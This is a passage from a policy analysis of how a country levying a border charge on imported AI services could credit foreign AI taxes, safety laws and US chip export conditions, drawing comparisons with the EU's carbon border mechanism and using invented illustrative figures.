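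The importing country would have to ask which country's officials could enter the data centre, inspect the servers and fine the operator. If French law imposed the safety duty but only Saudi officials could enter, the duty might go unenforced.

### Gulf taxes

Since January 2025 the UAE has charged large multinationals a domestic minimum top-up tax, which raises the tax on their profits there to 15%. It applies to groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million, so it should cover the local subsidiaries of the largest AI companies. Like other profit taxes, it earns no credit against the border charge.

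This tax can fall as a company installs more computing power, because the rules exempt some profit in proportion to the value of buildings and equipment. The exemption is currently about 7% of that value. A data centre company that makes €100 million of profit in Abu Dhabi and pays no other profit tax there would owe €15 million if it had almost no equipment. If it had €1 billion of buildings and chips, it could exempt about €70 million of profit and would owe 15% of the other €30 million, or €4.5 million.

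Saudi Arabia taxes foreign owners' profits at 20%. Both countries also have value-added tax, but they generally tax exported services at 0%. If Saudi Arabia later adopted an AI risk tax, any computing capacity or capital it gave developers in return for paying the tax would reduce the credit.

### One model, three places

Suppose a developer based in California trains a model in Texas and serves it from Abu Dhabi to customers in a European country. As in the earlier examples, it sells €500 million of services in that country and owes a border charge of €20 million, made up of €15 million for loss of control and €5 million for misuse. These amounts are invented. The location of the servers doesn't affect the charge, but it might affect the credit.

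Under the laws of December 2026, only the rules of the developer's home state, California, could earn it a discount. If the developer's safety framework is strong, California's SB 53 could justify a provisional discount of perhaps 10% (€1.5 million) on the charge for loss of control. Texas has had an AI law since January 2026, but it mostly forbids building AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully, and doesn't require developers to test frontier models. Abu Dhabi has no relevant rule. If the European country considered only the rules at the training site or the serving site, the developer would lose the discount.

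Trade law doesn't settle which country counts. Under GATS, a service belongs to the country it is supplied from, which here is the UAE. The supplier belongs to the country whose law it is organised under, which is the United States. The duty of equal treatment covers both services and suppliers, so either government might complain about a refusal of credit.

The choice would matter much more if Texas and Abu Dhabi taxed AI risk. Suppose Texas introduced a training tax, €6 million of which was attributable to sales in this European country. Suppose also that Abu Dhabi taxed exported AI services at 1% to reflect misuse abroad, and collected €5 million on the same sales. California still has its safety law and no tax.

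| Regime that counts | Reduction at the border | Border charge due | Total paid to all three treasuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's (California) | €1.5 million | €18.5 million | €29.5 million |
| The training site's (Texas) | €6 million | €14 million | €25 million |
| The serving site's (Abu Dhabi) | €5 million | €15 million | €26 million |
| Each for the part it covers | €12.5 million | €7.5 million | €18.5 million |

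A domestic competitor with the same sales and precautions would get the same 10% discount and pay €18.5 million. The two developers are on equal terms only in the last row. The EU's carbon rules similarly add up the prices producers have paid in different countries at different stages.

Each of the other options has some merit. Wherever the machines are, the developer decides how to test the model, what it refuses to do and which customers to turn away. The training site's government can inspect the model before anyone uses it. The serving site's government has jurisdiction over the building where the model runs and could cut off its electricity in an emergency.

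The serving site is the worst of the three to rely on alone because it is easy to change. A developer can send European requests to a different data centre by changing its software. If the credit depended only on the serving site's regime, a developer could route its traffic through a country with a well-regarded law and get the full discount for a model trained with no oversight. A developer can also move its legal headquarters, though moving the engineers who control the model is slower. It can move a training run too, but only if enormous computing capacity is available elsewhere.

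Crediting each government for its own part removes most of the gain from such moves. The tax in Texas could reduce only the €15 million for loss of control, and Abu Dhabi's tax could reduce only the €5 million for misuse. If Abu Dhabi handled 60% of the European sales and a data centre in a country without an AI tax handled the rest, Abu Dhabi would collect 1% of €300 million, so the credit would be €3 million.

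Officials should apply the discount for California's safety law before subtracting the tax paid in Texas, because the discount corrects the estimate of the harm, from €15 million to €13.5 million. Subtracting the €6 million tax then leaves a charge of €7.5 million. If officials subtracted the tax first and took 10% off the remainder, they would charge €8.1 million, and the developer would lose part of the discount because it had paid a tax.

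This approach takes more work than picking one country. Officials need documents from up to three governments, and they may disagree about where a stage ends. For example, developers often keep training a model after its main training run, and may do so in another country. The work still seems manageable because officials only have to examine places that tax or regulate the risk.

Taxes and safety rules probably need different treatment here. A developer pays a tax to one government for one activity, so it makes sense to match the tax to the stage. But the same engineers may protect the model in both Texas and Abu Dhabi, so the importing country should give one discount for all the safety rules that bind the developer, as it would for overlapping American state laws.

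### Do conditions on American chips count as safety rules?

A data centre in Abu Dhabi also depends on the United States for its most advanced chips, and the US government can attach conditions to their sale. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to Humain and to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, on condition that they meet strict security and reporting requirements. Those requirements bind companies in the Gulf more tightly than anything in the UAE's AI charter, so the importing country should consider them, even though neither Gulf government imposed them.

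The Gulf states' AI regimes are relevant mainly to model theft. It is harder to steal a model from a data centre that controls who can enter, monitors its networks and accounts for every chip. A thief could use a stolen model without the developer's filters, so better security deserves a discount on the part of the charge that covers misuse of stolen models. Better security does much less to reduce the risk that the developer loses control of the model itself, and it does nothing to stop a paying customer from committing fraud.

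Even for theft the discount should be modest, because the developer keeps copies of the model in more than one place. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing the copy in Texas and a 1% chance of stealing the one in Abu Dhabi. The chance that they get at least one is about 2%. If the licence conditions halve the risk in Abu Dhabi, the total falls by a quarter, to about 1.5%. If €2 million of the €5 million misuse charge is for stolen models, the discount should be a quarter of that €2 million, or €500,000. The developer should get no discount if it has already earned one for the same security measures under another rule.

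However, many of the companies most likely to serve Europe from Abu Dhabi no longer need a licence for advanced chips. In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which controls exports of sensitive technology, moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that exports of advanced chips there still need a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list includes UAE government agencies and eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but not Anthropic. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are on it for 270 days, until about 10 April 2027, and must then become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay.

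A company that needs no licence has no licence conditions to show the importing country. Its place on the list is some evidence, because the bureau considers the compliance record of companies that apply. But the bureau named the eight American companies in the rule itself, and The National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the application process undefined. Chips for Saudi Arabia, which didn't get the same upgrade, generally still need a licence. An American developer could therefore have better evidence of security for a data centre in Riyadh than for one in Abu Dhabi, even though the American government trusts Abu Dhabi more.

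Other conditions have nothing to do with safety. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, approvals for chips in the UAE depend on the country's commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. That commitment is a price for access to chips, so it earns no credit against the border charge.

The importing country should therefore assess each condition separately. A developer that wants a discount should supply the licence terms and an independent report that the data centre meets them. Governments often keep such terms confidential, so some developers with good security may be unable to supply them.

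### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The United States has since tightened its control over who uses the chips. A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a new rule meant to prevent this. The bureau filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November.

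Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main requirement. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of a chip's power. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, would reach it. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

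The rule could affect the developer in the example. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that it has no exception for data centres run by American companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says it also covers computing power that a customer uses to train or supply models for restricted companies. A Chinese carmaker's factory in Hungary has a Chinese parent, so serving it from Abu Dhabi on a large enough scale might require a licence.

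The rule makes little difference to the border charge because it is based on nationality. A Chinese insurance company could trigger the licence requirement, but a British fraudster with a rented server would not. Denying computing power to Chinese developers may slow them down, but it doesn't make the American model in Abu Dhabi any safer. The rule does force data centres to find out who owns their customers, and a developer could use those records to look for criminals.

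More importantly, the rule removed an export control on the weights of advanced models and a programme that approved data centres in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Both were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the programme set access and security conditions for data centres. The Trump administration had already said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, so developers' security probably hasn't changed. But an importing country could have recognised the programme's conditions as a common security standard, and now it has to rely on individual licences.

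Holland & Knight also lists a new licence requirement for chips going to the UAE, with an exception for approved companies. This looks much like the July rule, but the November rule seems to correct an omission. According to Mondaq, the bureau had stated the requirement for one category of chips only in the July rule's introduction, not in the regulation itself.

The new control on data centres may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the bureau used to say its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, and that it had supported a bill to extend its powers, which hasn't become law. If an importing country gave any discount because of the control, it should be ready to withdraw that discount.

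### The threatened tax on data centres abroad

The tax that President Trump threatened on 20 November (section 1) would directly target the Abu Dhabi part of the example. His reason, quoted in Gulf News, was that "China will take all of" the data centres that American companies build in other countries. He also mentioned other penalties without specifying them. Four months earlier, his administration had made it easier for eight American companies to use advanced chips in the UAE.

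This assessment rests only on what he said, because no further details are available. A tax on building abroad would fall on a data centre in Abu Dhabi and spare an identical one in Texas, even if both ran the same model with the same safeguards. The tax wouldn't depend on the harm, so the European country should give no credit for it. It is unclear whether the tax would reach an American developer that rents space in a data centre built by a Gulf company.

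The developer could still change the credit by moving the servers. If it served Europe from Texas, it would stop paying the invented €5 million tax in Abu Dhabi and lose the credit for it. Its border charge would rise from €7.5 million to €12.5 million. It would still pay €18.5 million altogether, but the €5 million would go to the European country instead of Abu Dhabi.

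## How would governments and developers respond to a credit?

A full credit lets the exporting government tax its developer's €500 million of sales in the importing country at 4% and keep the €20 million that would otherwise go abroad. The developer is no worse off (see section 1). As before, all figures about AI are invented.

That government may also want its developer to undercut foreign competitors, and it can help by quietly handing the money back:

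| What the exporting government does | Revenue it keeps | Border charge | Developer's net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levies no tax | €0 | €20 million | €20 million |
| Taxes the sales at 4% | €20 million | €0 | €20 million |
| Taxes them and secretly refunds everything | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Refunds everything, and the importing country finds out | €0 | €20 million | €20 million |

A secret refund costs the exporting government nothing compared with having no tax. The government could instead pay the developer €20 million to cover the border charge, but its taxpayers would bear the cost.

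The refund also removes the developer's incentive to reduce harm. Suppose the tax is one euro for each euro of expected harm, and the developer could spend €3 million to cut that harm from €20 million to €15 million. Without a refund, this would save the developer €5 million in tax, so it spends the money. If the tax is fully refunded, the developer saves nothing by spending the €3 million, so it doesn't, and the expected harm stays at €20 million. If the importing country subtracts the refund from the credit, its own charge restores the incentive.

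A fixed grant of €20 million would leave the incentive intact because it doesn't depend on the tax bill. Officials should still subtract it, for the same reason that the EU subtracts free allowances.

Grants that a developer must spend on safety are harder to judge. Under the EU's draft rules of May 2026, carbon revenue spent on decarbonising the plant that paid it would not reduce the deduction, according to Eurometal's *EC launches draft on CBAM carbon credit deductions*. This makes sense if the money pays for work that wouldn't otherwise happen. But a developer that already spends €50 million a year on safety could use a €20 million grant to replace its own money, which would make the grant worth as much to it as unrestricted cash.

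The importing country should apply the same test to its own developers. The EU is open to criticism here. SteelOrbis' *European Commission* reports that 15 member states paid €6.9 billion in 2025 to compensate industries for indirect carbon costs, which reach them through electricity prices. The Commission has also proposed a fund to reimburse part of the carbon costs of goods that face cheaper, dirtier competition. This fund looks much like the refunds that the EU subtracts from foreign carbon prices. The compensation for indirect costs isn't an exact match, because CBAM doesn't yet charge for steelmakers' indirect emissions.

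### A tax on exports alone

A tax on exports alone does not cover the models that developers sell at home, even though fraud or accidents involving those models could harm people in the importing country.

Such a tax also gives the developer little reason to make the underlying model safer. Suppose the developer sells €500 million in each of six countries, including its own, and could spend €30 million to halve the harm from its model. If a tax on all six markets starts at €120 million and falls in proportion to the harm, halving the harm saves €60 million in tax and is worth the expense. If the tax covers only sales to one charging country, halving the harm saves €10 million, so the developer leaves the model as it is.

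The EU's rule that a carbon price must apply wherever the goods are sold would close this gap, but a government would be more willing to accept it if more countries imposed the border charge. If only one foreign country charges, a home tax on all sales raises the developer's total bill from €20 million to €120 million. If all five foreign markets charge, the bill rises only from €100 million to €120 million, and the exporting country's treasury collects the full €120 million. Importing countries would therefore have much more influence if they acted together.

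### The proposed American export fee

In an April 2026 Brookings proposal, Patnaik and colleagues worked out a plan of this kind for carbon, based on a voluntary export fee. An American exporter could choose to pay the US Treasury a fee at the CBAM price, and its European customer would deduct the payment from the CBAM charge. Patnaik and colleagues cite estimates that CBAM will charge imports from the United States about $300 million to $400 million a year, or 2–3% of its expected revenue. The fee could therefore raise at most about $400 million a year, and only if every exporter took part.

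The fee is voluntary because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exported articles. To persuade exporters to do the extra paperwork, the plan would put the revenue in a clean manufacturing fund open only to firms that pay the fee.

Patnaik and colleagues wrote before the EU had settled its deduction rules, and they accepted that it might refuse to deduct the fee. Under the final criteria, as reported in SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, a voluntary fee on exports alone would almost certainly earn no credit, although this is an inference and not a Commission decision on the proposal. The fund is also a problem because the EU subtracts compensation from the amount paid. An exporter that paid $1 million and received a $600,000 grant might be treated as having paid only $400,000.

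Redesigning the fee doesn't help much. A compulsory version would conflict with the Constitution. Patnaik and colleagues consider a user fee, which exporters would pay in return for a public service such as port maintenance, but they point out that the service could count as compensation. A carbon price on all production would fit the EU's criteria far better, but they see no prospect of one in the short term.

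An American tax on exported AI services might face the same constitutional objection, although the clause refers to "Articles exported" and may not cover services. The objection could matter less in practice. Patnaik and colleagues describe the Trump administration's deal to tax sales of AI chips to China as a clear export tax. They say it has survived because the chip makers, who could sue, prefer it to the earlier restrictions.

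### Has CBAM led other countries to price carbon?

Türkiye, China and India had a lot at stake when the charge began, as they were the leading sources of imports covered by CBAM in the first six days of January 2026, according to SteelOrbis' *CBAM implementation begins smoothly as Turkey, China and India emerge* (2026). All three now have carbon markets that the EU recognises. The EU proposed CBAM in July 2021 and adopted it in May 2023, so the dates of their schemes are a first clue to whether CBAM influenced them.

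Türkiye fits the timing best. *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026), by the Turkish law firm Hergüner Bilgen Üçer, describes a climate law of July 2025 and a regulation of 27 August 2026 that set up the carbon market. Plants covered by the regulation must trade allowances if they emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year, while smaller ones only monitor and report. The firm presents these laws as part of Türkiye's response to the EU's green policies. However, Türkiye has its own target of net zero emissions by 2053, and the new regulation replaced monitoring rules that dated from 2014, long before CBAM. The EU charge probably hastened the market without being the only reason for it. In December 2026 the market's rules were only three months old, so its prices were still weak evidence of how strict it would be.

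India's case is less clear. Its government created the Carbon Credit Trading Scheme in June 2023, a month after the EU adopted CBAM, but parliament had passed the enabling law in December 2022, and India had run a trading scheme for energy savings since 2012. The carbon scheme is a baseline-and-credit system (see section 2).

Eurometal cites a consultancy's estimate that the Indian scheme will cost €8.50 a tonne at first and just under €13 by 2029, but it doesn't specify whether that means a tonne of steel or of carbon dioxide. The CBAM cost of Indian hot-rolled coil, a basic steel product, is about €250 per tonne of steel at default emissions and a €75 certificate price. If the estimate is per tonne of steel, the Indian scheme would offset about 3% of that cost at first and 5% by 2029. If it is per tonne of carbon dioxide and applies to all 4.7 tonnes of default emissions, the scheme would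 offset 16% at first and 24% by 2029. Indian firms pay only when they miss their targets, so the real shares should be lower.

China's carbon market shows why timing alone is weak evidence that a border charge changed another country's policy. China opened its national market to power stations in July 2021, after years of regional pilots and in the same month that the EU proposed CBAM. It extended the market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, just before CBAM began charging for imports of those goods, but it had planned to include heavy industry long before then.

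The evidence would be stronger if countries that export a lot of steel to Europe adopted carbon prices sooner than similar countries that don't. Even then, researchers would have to allow for climate targets, budget needs and pressure from other trading partners. ICAP, an international forum of governments interested in carbon markets, says the crediting rules are "expected to promote" carbon pricing abroad, but that is a forecast. The EU published the detailed rules only in November 2026, so they can't explain earlier schemes, but the general promise of a deduction in the 2023 regulation could.

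Indian costs also suggest that the incentive to keep the revenue has limits. Global ELR's *European Commission publishes draft implementing rules on CBAM carbon price deductions* (2026) points out that a low foreign price earns only a modest deduction. A government that mainly wanted the EU's revenue would therefore set a price close to the EU's. An AI credit may similarly lead some countries to introduce a tax, but at a lower rate than the border charge. If the exporting country taxed AI at 0.5%, the developer in the example would still owe €17.5 million of its €20 million border charge.

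### Safer versions for the countries that charge

Developers can respond too, by selling a safer version of a model in the importing country and a riskier one elsewhere. Steel exporters have a similar option. Suppose a company has a clean plant and a dirty plant of equal size and has been selling Europe equal amounts of steel from each. It could start sending Europe only clean steel and sell the dirty steel elsewhere. European importers would then pay less in carbon charges, but both plants would emit as much as before. Emissions fall only if the company cleans up the dirty plant or shifts production to cleaner plants.

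AI is different because a developer can copy the safer version at almost no cost, so selling it in one country doesn't leave less for others. If a medical chatbot gives fewer wrong answers in the importing country and as many as before elsewhere, total harm has fallen.

The benefit is smaller for misuse, because criminals can work across borders. Suppose fraudsters in the importing country cause €6 million of expected harm to its residents and fraudsters abroad cause €4 million. The safer version halves the harm from local fraudsters to €3 million, but some of them open foreign accounts and use the riskier version to cause another €2 million. Total harm falls from €10 million to €9 million, a reduction of 10%, whereas an evaluator who tested only the local version would have reported 50%.

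Making a separate version of a model for the importing country often does little to reduce the risk of losing control of it. Adding filters, for example, hardly changes that risk if the developer still trains, stores and uses the same underlying model. The filters should therefore earn no discount on the part of the charge that covers loss of control.

The importing country could refuse any discount unless the developer sells the same version everywhere. But this may lead the developer to make no version safer. Suppose strict safeguards also put off some legitimate customers, which costs the developer €2 million a year in each of its six markets. A discount is worth €6 million in each country that charges:

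| Countries that charge | Gain from safeguards only there | Gain from safeguards everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| One | €4 million | −€6 million |
| Three | €12 million | €6 million |

If only one country imposed the charge, the developer would give up the discount rather than comply with a single-version rule, and even local users would lose protection. If three countries imposed it, the developer would make the model safer everywhere, although it would earn more by selling separate versions. This strict rule therefore works better when several countries adopt it together.

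Until then, it seems better to treat misuse and loss of control differently. Officials could base the misuse discount on the version sold in their country, and reduce it to allow for criminals who switch to foreign versions. They could base the loss-of-control discount on the riskiest version the developer runs anywhere, including internally. The second rule has two drawbacks. Evaluators would need access to models that the importing country's residents can't buy, and a developer might lose the discount because it keeps a less restricted version for security researchers, even if it guards that version well.

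### The EU's December 2026 deal

The EU has begun to act against this problem in steel. On 1 December 2026, its member states and Parliament reached a provisional deal to tighten CBAM, with stronger measures against "resource shuffling". Both sides still have to adopt it formally, and the legal text isn't public.

The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the member states' negotiating position from June, shows how such a measure could work. It defines harmful shuffling as a company with several plants deliberately sending Europe its cleanest goods without a plan to clean up the rest of its production. The definition applies only if the company doesn't face a carbon price comparable to the EU's. The Commission would identify the products and countries where shuffling is most likely, and importers of those goods would have to prove that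 it hadn't happened. Importers who couldn't would have to use the EU's default emissions figures instead of the clean plant's.

This approach is fairly careful because it burdens only importers of high-risk goods, but it reverses the usual burden of proof. A firm that sends Europe steel from its clean plant may struggle to prove why, since that plant may just be nearer a port. An AI rule could likewise withhold the discount when a developer can't show which versions it sells elsewhere. The AI rule should be easier to apply because there are few developers and officials can compare versions directly.

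The deal also extends the charge to more processed goods, so that a foreign producer can't avoid it by turning steel into a simple machine part before exporting it. According to ABC Color's *La UE acuerda extender su arancel de carbono en frontera* (2026), the Commission proposed adding 180 products, a parliamentary committee wanted 457, and the two sides settled on 417. The charge will apply to them from January 2028. SteelOrbis reports that, among other tests, carbon costs must make up at least 5% of a product's total cost for it to be included. It also reports that the extension should raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year.

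An AI charge would have the same gap if it covered chatbots but not accounting software with a chatbot inside. A minimum share of cost, like the EU's 5%, would exempt products in which AI is a minor feature. Exempting small sales would create another gap, because sellers could split a large order into small ones. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports* reports that, from July 2028, all online and other distance sales of covered goods will need certificates whatever their value, and that the seller will be responsible. This should prevent order splitting, but it also means more paperwork for small sellers. A similar AI rule could lead some of them to stop serving the importing country.

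### Allies, bargains and retaliation

Even a well-designed credit is valuable enough that the importing government may want to use it as a favour, recognising an ally's weak safety law and refusing a rival's stronger one. Published criteria, assessment by an independent body and court review would guard against this, and would help the government meet its WTO duty to treat exporting countries equally. But these safeguards take time. If an assessment lasts a year, a developer that deserves a 30% discount pays €6 million too much, unless the importing country refunds it later. Ministers would also lose the freedom to reward a friendly government that is still improving its rules.

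Trade negotiators may offer recognition in exchange for something unrelated, such as lower tariffs on cars. The EU came close to this with carbon in its July 2025 trade agreement with the United States, when it promised "additional flexibilities" in how it applies CBAM. Patnaik and colleagues suggest that one of these could be accepting the export fee they propose. Accepting the fee would be hard to reconcile with rules that require other countries to have binding schemes.

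The EU's trade agreement with India is a better model. According to Eurometal, annexes to the January 2026 agreement provide for cooperation on using data from India's carbon scheme to update the default emissions for Indian goods. That could lower Indian exporters' bills by making the emissions figures more accurate.

The law on an AI border charge could allow a concession to count toward a credit only if it reduces the risk being charged or helps measure it. Access for safety evaluators would qualify, but a promise to buy more gas would not. The government would also have to publish its assessment and the revenue it expected to lose. This rule could be expensive, because the government would have to refuse tariff cuts worth €100 million to its carmakers even if they were offered in return for a €6 million discount on the charge.

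Exporting countries may also retaliate. Patnaik and colleagues report that India and Brazil have threatened to challenge CBAM at the WTO, and Jones Day's *The CBAM Definitive Phase* (2026) warns that partners who see the charge as protectionist may take other action. A country that collects €20 million from a foreign developer could face tariffs that cost its exporters far more. It can reduce this risk by charging its own developers equally and by introducing the charge together with other countries, so that an exporting country would have to retaliate against all of them. But the group may then have to accept the rate and start date of its most reluctant member.

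The importing country could also write an emergency exemption into the law. The December deal will let the EU temporarily exempt goods in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that harm its internal market (Shah and Meijer, 2026, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*). Sustained price increases can also justify an exemption. These clauses protect European buyers, but a similar clause for AI could help if retaliation cut off a service that hospitals needed.

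An exit clause attracts lobbying, however. CBAM had been charging importers for less than three months when Jones Day reported that some policymakers wanted to suspend it for fertilisers to help farmers. An exit clause also gives other governments less reason to introduce matching taxes. If the importing country suspended its border charge, a developer whose government had introduced a matching tax would still owe €20 million at home, while competitors from countries without one would owe nothing. The developer's government would then regret having introduced the tax.

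ABC Color reports that the European Parliament had opposed the exemptions and wanted to spend CBAM revenue on helping the industries that suffered. An importing country could likewise spend revenue from its AI charge on helping hospitals that depend on foreign AI. The aid would use some of the revenue, but developers would still pay for the risk.
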